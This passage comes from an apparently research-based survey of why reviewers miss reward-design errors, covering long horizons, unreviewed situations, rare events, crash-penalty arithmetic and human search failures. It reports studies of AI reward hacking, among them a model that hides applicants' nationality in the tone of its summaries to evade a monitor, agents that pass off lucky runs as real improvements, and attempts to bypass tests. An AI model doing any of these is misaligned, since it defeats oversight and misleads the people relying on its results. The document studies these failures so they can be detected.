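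The experiments do show what such a hack can look like. In one, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Another copy of the model read the rewritten text and deducted reward for any mention of nationality. By design, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70 percent of the time.

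After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made better decisions than it could have without knowing nationality, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance dropped sharply.

The model was passing the information to itself through the tone of its summaries. A Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the model's summary described as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, the summary warned of very little disposable income. A loan officer might honestly have written either sentence. Someone would have to compare the summaries to notice the bias, and would also need to see the decisions that followed to understand its purpose.

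One run suggests that the monitor did not cause the model to hide this behaviour. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still did not mention nationality and still encoded it in the summary.

The researchers' remedy, which gives the paper its name, trains the agent on each step separately. The reward for a step is its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be later. Planting a signal for later steps then earns the model no extra reward. In the loan task, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference. The experts in Hungry Thirsty went wrong because they judged states one at a time while the agent maximised a sum. This method reduces that mismatch by making the agent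 optimise one step at a time too.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent hacks that take one step, such as writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect. It may also reduce performance, because the agent gets no credit for a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge well. When the researchers based the estimate on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden use of nationality returned. In 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems then in use.

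### Evidence scattered through a long record

In the loan task, a reviewer had to compare a few short texts, while agents that work for hours can leave evidence across hundreds of actions. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on three machine-learning tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on hidden data.

In one task the correct answers are coin flips, so no honest method can expect to get more than half of them right. An agent can get a high public score anyway by trying many models and keeping the one that does best. The smallest version has 20 public test cases. One set of random guesses has about a 6 percent chance of getting at least 14 right, but with 50 independent sets, the chance that at least one does so is about 95 percent. Each attempt would look like ordinary research, but the agent cheats by making many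 attempts and reporting the luckiest one as a real improvement.

Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, examined 1,258 runs and agreed that 681 involved reward hacking. The steps they cited as evidence covered a median of 31.2 percent of the agent's interaction with the task. In the coin-flip task the median was 52.3 percent, and none of the 41 cases was directly visible in the submitted code. In other tasks, the hack was often visible in the code. When at least one judge considered a hack directly visible, the judges cited a median of only 8.7 percent of the program's lines. For those cases, a reviewer could save much time by reading the final program before the record of the interaction.

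Prasad and colleagues note that these figures show where the judges found evidence, not how likely a human monitor would be to detect the hacks. A judge may also cite dozens of steps when one would have been enough. The judges agreed on 86 percent of runs in the coin-flip task, compared with 97 and 98 percent in the other two. The lower agreement is consistent with scattered evidence being harder to assess, but the researchers attribute it to differences in how much the judges allowed for luck.

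*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how long such records can become. It reports 1,300 runs of AI agents on 20 large programming tasks, such as building a spreadsheet application. The runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person would have to read far less than that, because most of it is earlier material that the software sends to the model again with every request. Only about 0.5 percent is new text from the model, but that is still roughly 148,000 tokens per run, comparable to a full-length book, not counting the output of the programs the agent ran.

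An AI judge read the records and found at least one action that looked like an attempted exploit in 13.8 percent of runs. In 10.2 percent of runs, the agent submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the tests. None of these 132 attempts earned any reward, which is good evidence that the benchmark's defences work against exploits the judge could recognise. Desai and colleagues call the rates lower bounds because the audit cannot catch an exploit that leaves no trace. The audit would count a successful exploit of this kind as honest work.

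Teams that can't read all of the code tend to rely on automated tests, which may also become less informative as projects grow. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' pass rates on tests they can see with their pass rates on hidden tests that combine the same features. The gap widens by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* uses the gap as a measure of reward hacking. Some of it could instead come from honest mistakes in joining the parts of a large program, but the visible tests would be missing those mistakes too.

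All three projects relied on AI judges or automated tests. The projects show that the records are long and that evidence can be spread widely through them, but they do not measure how much length or spread lowers the share of errors that people find.

### Whether longer runs expose errors

Long runs arguably make errors easier to spot, because they give the agent more opportunities to misbehave in view of the reviewer. If an agent does something obviously wrong on an average of one step in a thousand, a 200-step run has an 18 percent chance of including at least one such step, while a 5,000-step run has a 99 percent chance.

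Errors that anyone would recognise on sight become more obvious the longer the agent runs. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that had to fetch a key in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Its learned reward gave credit for progress towards the key, so it climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. Another agent, learning to ride a bicycle, earned reward for getting closer to its destination and rode around it in circles.

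People can also recognise strange movement without knowing the reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of its authors rated videos of simulated robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

However, repetition reveals an error only if the repeated behaviour looks pointless. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually extends the time. If each short success is rewarded, the system can earn more by repeating the first exercise than by curing the patient, who would then stop coming. Any one session could look like competent treatment, and a reviewer would have to compare sessions over weeks to see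 that the patient was making no progress. The researchers expect that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this fault, but that the system might then repeat some other intermediate step instead.

Long runs did not prevent mistakes in Hungry Thirsty either. More than half of the experts submitted an invalid reward, even though each trained at least three agents and an agent that drinks for 200 steps is easy to recognise as a failure. Part of the reason may be that food and water moved to random corners for each new agent, so an expert could have tested a faulty reward only in layouts where it worked. Longer runs expose a faulty reward only if the agent encounters a situation where that reward makes it misbehave.

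### Letting software do the adding

If people go wrong by judging states one at a time, it should help to compare whole trajectories for them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks several trajectories, and software ranks the same trajectories by their returns. If P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree, then, when there are no ties, the score is:

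$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes 10 percent of the time has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would rank it below. The four options (a certain safe trip, staying parked, a certain crash and the risky car) form six pairs. The two rankings differ only on the risky car and the parked one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

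Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Many of the rewards came from the participants in Booth's experiment. When the practitioners saw only the rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They picked the better reward 93 percent of the time when they also saw the score, and 95 percent of the time when they saw both the score and a chart of the rankings. One participant complained that it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

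Six of the 11 spent longer when they had only the rewards, without the score, and still chose worse. But the test favoured the score. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true performance measure, so it contained no human mistakes, and the comparison did not count the time a real expert would need to produce the ranking.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners had the harder job of setting the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time, a human expert had judged the example landings. Agents trained on the rewards of the six participants who saw the score reached the landing pad in 63 percent of tests, compared with 20 percent for the five who did not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because there were so few participants and their results varied widely. Both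 groups could see the return of every example landing, which suggests that returns alone are not enough and that a summary of where they conflict with the expert's judgment helps. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

The score can reveal an error only if the ranked trajectories include behaviour that exposes it, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ as much as possible. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. This result is encouraging, but the task is small, with only 64 states in the 4×4 version once the positions of the food and water are fixed.

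## Large state spaces: situations nobody reviewed

Twelve trajectories were enough to judge rewards in Hungry Thirsty partly because few situations can arise there. Far more can arise in driving, so a reviewer can look at only a small share of them.

The relevant size of a state space is the number of situations in which, as far as the reviewer knows, the reward might rank the agent's options differently from the intended objective. *Coverage* is the share of those situations that the reviewer has examined. The total number of states is a poor measure of the problem. For example, giving every car one of ten paint colours multiplies the number of states without changing which driving is good or which driving scores well.

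Size in this sense is separate from horizon. A system that approves or rejects a single photograph has a horizon of one step, but the number of possible photographs is enormous. Size is also separate from how rare the unreviewed situations are. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers worked in clear weather and may have failed to specify that it should slow down on wet roads. Rain is common in many places, even if it never fell during the tests.

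### Counting combinations

Suppose a reviewer describes each driving situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether a cyclist is nearby. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If the reviewer watches 500 runs with 100 different combinations in each, the runs cover at most 50,000 combinations, or about 5 percent, and fewer if the same combinations appear in more than one run.

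This figure can make a review look worse than it is, because people generalise across similar situations and an error seldom affects just one combination. If a reward fails whenever three particular features are all present, it fails in one eighth of all combinations. A reviewer who looked at 30 random combinations would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one where the reward fails.

A review can also look better than it is when its sample leaves out part of the state space. If a car's reward fails whenever it rains and all 500 reviewed runs took place in dry weather, the reviewer won't see the error even though it affects half of the space. Another 5,000 dry runs would raise the coverage figure without revealing it. Generalising from these runs makes the problem worse, because the reviewer will assume that the car drives much the same in the rain.

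### What a written reward is evidence of

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a method for this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer, Alice, is programming a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, tests it on maps that contain only these, and writes a reward that favours dirt. The robot then encounters lava. Alice would want it to stay off, but her reward doesn't penalise lava because she never thought of it.

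The method treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and only in the environments where she tried it. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in their tests:

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*, E) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, V(\tilde{r}, r^*, E)\big)$$

Here r̃ is the written reward, r* is the intended one, and E is the test environment. V is the average return, measured by r*, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in E. β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

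Suppose Alice might have intended a lava penalty of 0 or 10. Her test maps contain no lava, so V is the same either way, and the reward she wrote doesn't change how likely each penalty is. A robot that reasons like this, and plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, will go around the lava, while one that takes the reward literally will drive across if that route is shorter.

Another of their tests shows that a situation can be new even when each of its parts is familiar. The robot has two terrain sensors, which always agree on Alice's maps, so it makes no difference there which one her reward relies on. On the new map, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The literal robot can head for the lava, while the cautious one goes to the terrain that both sensors identify as the target.

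These results come from simulations with an artificial designer, so they don't measure how often real engineers overlook hazards like lava when they write a reward. The method also worked less well when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier's labels are not a simple weighted sum of the raw sensor readings, which made the inference harder. A robot that avoids everything untested will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

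The ambiguity in the lava example also arises in other tasks. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping its distance from a person and a table. One reward worked well in two training environments, but many other rewards fitted the same behaviour there and led to very different movements in two new environments. More careful thought cannot always remove the problem, because a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will inhabit may be unable to write a reward that produces the intended behaviour, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves. If the designer can list the possible environments, and they share the same states and actions, an algorithm can efficiently find a reward that works in all of them, if one exists.

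### Choosing what the designer sees

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one such scheme, by Mindermann and colleagues, in which the designer repeatedly picks which of several rewards produces the best behaviour in the training environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) instead uses software to search for new environments in which the current reward might fail.

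The task was a simplified merge on a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. Varying the positions of the cars and cones gave about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment, too many for anyone to check by hand. The designer sets the reward's weights on six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The software then works out which other rewards are consistent with the designer's choices so far. It samples 64 environments, picks the one that would best distinguish between those rewards, and shows it to the designer, who revises the weights.

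He and Dragan tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts designed rewards over four rounds, with three ways of choosing the next environment and three random seeds, for a total of 36 designs. The alternatives to the software's choice were a random environment and the "most difficult" one, in which cars and cones stood closest to the agent. The researchers then counted violations of seven rules in the deployment environments:

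- driving too fast
- driving too slowly
- accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane

Rewards designed with the software's environments led to the fewest violations on average. The researchers report a statistically significant advantage with simulated designers but no significance test for the experts, so the size of the benefit for real people is uncertain.

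The environments that exposed errors were often ones a person might have skipped. In one, the agent crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Crowded roads looked harder but often revealed nothing new, probably because the designers had already dealt with crowding. Some of the failures that experts rated worst, including several near-collisions, broke none of the seven rules, so counting violations leaves out some of the behaviour that people object to.

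Each expert saw only a handful of the 274,000 environments, so the differences between methods came from which ones they saw. However, the software could only propose situations that its simulator contained, so if the simulator had no rain, the experts would never have seen a rainy environment.

A designer who fixes a reward for one environment may also break it in another. Ratner and colleagues studied this problem by having people either tune a single reward for several environments at once or write a separate reward for each one. In the second case, software combined the rewards using the same reasoning as inverse reward design. They recruited 30 people online for a grid navigation task with five environments and 60 for a robot arm task. Averaged over the two tasks, working on one environment at a time took 51 percent less time and led to 70 percent less *regret*, meaning intended reward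 lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in environments the participants hadn't seen.

The participants were not experts. They could see the correct path and only had to find weights that reproduced it, so the experiment tests how hard it is to make one formula fit many cases, without the added difficulty of deciding which path is correct.

Follow-up experiments, with about 80 people in each, help to explain the result:

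| What the researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Number of environments (3, 5, 7 or 9) | More environments took longer. Working separately gave lower regret overall, but saved significant time only with five |
| Share of the five terrain types present in each environment | Working separately helped most when three or four were present, and made little difference with two or all five |
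| How many different rewards produced the right path | Environments that few rewards could pass were harder to design for, but led to lower regret elsewhere |

The last finding matters most for reviewers. If almost any reward produces good behaviour in an environment, reviewers learn little about the reward from good behaviour there. Even a large review can miss most errors if it covers only such environments.

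### Later relatives of these experiments

No one appears to have repeated either experiment with people writing rewards. The closest later studies ask people to compare or demonstrate behaviour. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 25 participants chose between pairs of robot routes, and software inferred a reward from their choices. When the software designed environments to separate the plausible rewards, the inferred reward had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended one in a delivery task, compared with 0.57 for random environments. In a tabletop task the correlations were 0.97 and 0.75, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two methods also generated their routes differently, so the choice of environment may not explain the whole gap.

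*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) found that showing people a failure may not be enough for them to correct it. Twelve participants demonstrated how a robot arm should carry a mug while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people. The robot had already learned a reward from demonstrations that neglected one of these aims. Participants gave new demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its faulty reward, or after being told which aim the learned reward was uncertain about. Watching the robot helped no more than having no guidance. Only naming the neglected aim improved the learned reward on average, although participants had heard all four aims beforehand.

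Part of that improvement came from software that gave extra weight to the named aim, and the participants were not reviewing a formula. The experts in He and Dragan's study did seem to benefit from watching failures, perhaps because they could see the six features and adjust each one directly. A reviewer who can't do that may see evidence of a problem in a suitable environment and still not know what caused it.

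### When a stronger agent reaches new situations

The agent's ability affects which situations arise. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early systematic demonstration of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated environments: highway traffic, the response to COVID-19 in a city, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for these tasks and sorted them into three types.

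| Type | What is wrong with the reward | Example from the traffic task |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes |
| Ontological | It uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea | Average speed in place of average commute time |
| Scope | It measures the right thing over too small an area or period | Speed measured only near the merge |

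In the ontological example, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway. To use invented numbers, suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join, all with 3 kilometres to go. If the last car merges, everyone slows to 25 metres per second and takes 120 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. The average speed rises from 25 to 28.5 metres per second, counting the stationary car as zero. But if that car waits 20 minutes before completing its trip, the average commute rises from 120 to 160 seconds. The agents faced the same trade-off. Those with small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the traffic slightly, and those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

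As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine misspecified rewards. In four of these cases it fell suddenly, with a change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. But in Riverraid, one misspecified reward encouraged the agent to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally did better by the game's own score as well.

A reviewer who approved the traffic reward after watching a small network would have seen no car that refused to merge. That failure appeared with the larger network, although the reward and the road were the same. Anyone would probably have recognised it on video, but the review would have failed at the first of the four steps because the sample did not include it. An approval based on behaviour therefore covers the reward only when it is used with the agents that the reviewer watched, and it no longer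 holds for a more capable agent.

Comparing scores under the faulty and true rewards would not have reliably revealed the fault. Over samples of 30 runs, the two rewards were positively correlated in nearly every task tested, including some where training later made them diverge. The exception was the average-speed reward, which was negatively correlated with the true reward, so a reviewer who could measure commute times might have caught it early.

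Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors, which compared each new agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60 percent chance of rating a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The study did not ask people to look for the errors.

Later tests on language models have found similar thresholds, along with less orderly patterns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on flawed rewards while tracking a clean one. In runs where hacking developed, the flawed reward kept rising after a certain training step while the clean reward fell or levelled off. That step varied widely between runs, so a reviewer who approves an early version can't easily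 tell how long later versions will stay acceptable. Some of the models that learned to hack also scored only slightly lower on a general test of answer quality.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) had a model produce several answers to each question and kept the one that a faulty reward scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the true reward sometimes fell from the start. In other cases it fell or stayed flat, then suddenly rose. Extrapolating from a weaker system can therefore overestimate or underestimate the true reward of a stronger one.

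Warning signs may appear before hacking does. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only in models large enough that direct probing showed they could model what the grader rewards. Instruction-tuned models showed more of this ability than their untuned versions, although safety training could partly prevent it from leading to hacking. Reviewers of a weaker model could test for the ability instead of waiting for an exploit. None of these three studies measured whether people noticed anything.

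Reviewers can also consider situations that no agent has reached. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) studied pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, much as Pan and colleagues did. Their software invents pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules, and a judge picks the better one. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. The resulting rewards matched the intended ones better than rewards that a language model wrote from a description of the task. Giving the model an extremely detailed description often produced no better reward than giving it no description of the objective. The judges were simulated, so we don't yet know how well people would make these comparisons.

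### Errors in a sixteen-cell grid

People can miss reward errors even when the state space is small. Many of the experts who wrote rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task got them wrong, though its grid has only 16 cells. Counting the 12 ways to place food and water in the corners, the task has 768 states, few enough to list on paper. The reward distinguished only four cases, and the experts had considered all four.

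The experts' main mistake seems to have been failing to add up rewards over time, which has nothing to do with the size of the state space. But variation in layout may also have contributed, since some rewards failed only when food and water were far apart, and the expert may never have tested that layout.

A large state space does not always hide errors. CoastRunners can display an astronomical number of different images, but the circling boat was still obvious within seconds.

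*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates why the variety of tests matters as well as their number. The study used software to infer a reward from an expert's routes through mazes with three goals. With mazes designed to be informative, the software located all three goals within three rounds. With randomly generated mazes, it found only one, and further rounds still did not reveal all three because the expert's best route always led to the same goal, even in new mazes.

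Untested variation therefore explains the evidence better than the size of the state space does. The support for this conclusion is indirect, because none of these experiments enlarged the state space while holding constant both the features that affect the reward and the reviewer's chance to see them vary. Size probably still matters, because each new feature is one more thing a reviewer may not vary.

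Individual features are much easier to cover than their combinations. With 20 yes-or-no features, eight well-chosen situations can show all four settings of every pair. An error that depends on three features could still go unnoticed, as could one that depends on a feature missing from the list.

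## Rare events: errors the reviewed sample does not contain

Varying the right features doesn't help if the situation that exposes an error almost never arises. A *rare event* is one with a small probability p of happening in any one run. For example, a child might run in front of a self-driving car in one drive out of 10,000. The probability depends on the agent as well as the task, because an agent that gets reward from an event will learn to cause it, as the CoastRunners boat learned to circle. Errors that only a rare event would expose are therefore hardest to spot when the agent can't cause the event or gains too little from it to try.

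A rare event may never occur in the runs that the reviewer examines. If it does occur, the reviewer may miss it, since people are worse at spotting things they seldom see. The reward may also assign the event the wrong value, so that the agent accepts a risk its designers would refuse, even though the reward ranks individual outcomes correctly.

### How much a clean record proves

If runs are independent and the event has the same probability p in each, the chance that n runs contain no case of it is:

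$$P(\text{absent}) = (1-p)^n$$

If each drive has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error, a reviewer who watches 300 drives has about a 74 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of never seeing one. If the cars then made a million trips, the error would happen about 1,000 times.

An agent that trains for a million simulated runs also meets the event about 1,000 times, which may be often enough to learn from it. The reward can then shape how the agent behaves in a situation its reviewers have never seen.

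The same formula tells reviewers what a clean record is worth. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs, set the chance of a clean record to 5 percent and solve:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the event could still happen in up to 1 percent of runs, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the true rate were above 3/n, n clean runs would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This is a weaker claim than saying the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand.

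The rule assumes that the reviewed runs resemble future ones, so 300 drives in dry weather can't bound the error rate in rain. It also assumes that the reviewer notices every event. A reviewer who notices only a share h of them can conclude only that p is below about 3/(hn). If h is 0.7, the bound after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. Studies of how people search for rare things suggest that 0.7 is realistic and sometimes too high.

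### Why people miss what they seldom see

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target and varied its prevalence, the share of images that contained it. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Researchers have since found this *prevalence effect* with letters, moving displays, road hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images.

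Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast screening service. Half of the added cases showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that cancer stayed at about 1 percent of everything the radiologists read. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Their false alarm rate was 27 percent in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance.

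Most of the cancers that the clinic missed were visible. Of the 15, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful.

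Detection gets much worse when targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which game players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency. It depended on how often each item appeared, not on how often the players met illegal items in general. A team that catches some form of cheating every day may therefore be poor at spotting an exploit that turns up once a year.

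The usual explanation for missing rare targets is that searchers raise their threshold for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that low prevalence raised the threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Searchers' ability to tell targets from everything else did not change reliably, and the size of the threshold shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. The average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

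Other causes probably contribute. Eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Some misses in the laboratory are hasty answers that people correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Telling reviewers to flag more cases should help if their threshold is too high, but shorter sessions might help more if their minds are wandering.

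Attempts to reduce the effect have often increased both hits and false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including searching in pairs and forcing slower answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped, inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people after each answer whether they were right. False alarms also rose. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding fake targets helped people find more of the targets but almost tripled false alarms, to 20 percent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that paying more for rare targets has also improved detection, although prevalence still influenced people more than the payments did.

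All of these people were looking at pictures. Reading the record of an agent's behaviour is similar in that most cases are sound and the reviewer decides when to move on. Watching a video of an agent driving is less similar, because the reviewer has to catch a signal that comes and goes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this from searching an image that stays in view. In a simulation of multi-camera surveillance, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, participants who faced two threats in two hours missed them about 45 percent of the time.

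A reward error should also be harder to recognize than a gun in a baggage scan, because the screener knows what a gun looks like and the reviewer may not know what form the error will take. No published experiment seems to have varied how often agents misbehave and counted how many cases human readers miss, so we can only guess how much rarity affects reward reviewers.

Rarity could affect reviewers of agents less than it affects people in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave people feedback after every answer, perhaps because repeatedly hearing that "nothing there" was correct reminded them how rare targets were. Without that feedback, the effect disappeared in an experiment on road hazards and in another on abnormal blood cells. In some classification tasks, people became more willing to report a rare category. Reviewers of agents seldom find out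 immediately what they missed, so they may resemble the groups without feedback. But the radiologists in the clinic missed 30 percent, and they presumably got little immediate feedback either.

### Paying for crashes

Looking up the penalty for a crash in the written reward is easy, but judging whether it is large enough is harder. Take again the driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It ranks these outcomes as almost anyone would. But the agent chooses between policies, and one that crashes in a share q of its drives earns on average:

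$$10(1-q) - 50q = 10 - 60q$$

As before, driving scores higher than staying parked at a crash rate of 10 percent. It does so at any crash rate q below 1/6, so this reward favours a car that crashes on almost one trip in six over one that never drives.

The rarer the designers want crashes to be, the larger the crash penalty has to be. If a safe trip scores S, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −C, then driving scores better on average than staying parked whenever the crash rate is below S/(S + C). Designers who would rather leave the car parked than accept more than one crash in 100,000 trips therefore need a penalty of about 100,000 times S. A penalty of five times S already sounds severe, and few people would arrive at the larger number by asking themselves how bad a crash is compared with a good trip.

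The penalty also affects how the agent drives once it is on the road. A car that crashes once in 1,000 trips earns an average of 9.94 per trip, only 0.6 percent less than a perfect driver. If the reward also subtracts 0.01 for each second of travel, the agent gains by taking an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of crashing whenever doing so saves more than six seconds. A reviewer who watched 300 of its trips would probably see no crashes, only brisk, competent driving.

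Knox and colleagues used this break-even test when they compared nine published driving rewards with drunk teenage drivers. For each reward, they solved for the chance of success s at which staying parked is worth exactly as much as a gamble between arriving and crashing halfway. They then converted this into distance per crash:

$$\text{distance per crash} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a trip}$$

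In the example above, s is 5/6, so for each crash the car completes five trips and drives half of a sixth trip. If trips are 10 kilometres long, it crashes once every 55 kilometres.

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for the drunk teenagers and still be approved. That estimate is rough because it multiplies police-reported collisions by a risk factor for alcohol, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to justify that reward.

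One practical argument for low crash penalties is that an agent crashes constantly while it is learning, and if the penalty is too large, it may learn that staying still earns more reward than driving. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. A penalty small enough to keep an unskilled agent practising will be far too small for a competent one, so if designers never raise it, the final agent will still crash too readily.

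The test is one of eight that Knox and colleagues propose. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Does it need runs of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how the agent behaves instead of what it achieves, with no guarantee that they are harmless | No |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that the reward ranks against human consensus | No |
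| Risk tolerance | A break-even risk higher than people would accept | No |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that the reward encourages | Yes |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term in the reward | No |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers who tuned the reward to improve their agents' performance | No, but the reviewer must know how they worked |
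| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, stopping conditions or length of time step | No |

Only the check for loopholes relies on watching trained agents, so the others can still work when the event never occurs in the reviewed runs. The risk check, however, needs a figure from outside the reward for how much risk people would accept. Knox and colleagues suggest that stating rewards in money could supply such figures. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 and a fatal crash costs that amount, driving breaks even at one death in about 1.2 million trips. A reviewer can compare that rate with accident statistics.

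### Screening every run with software

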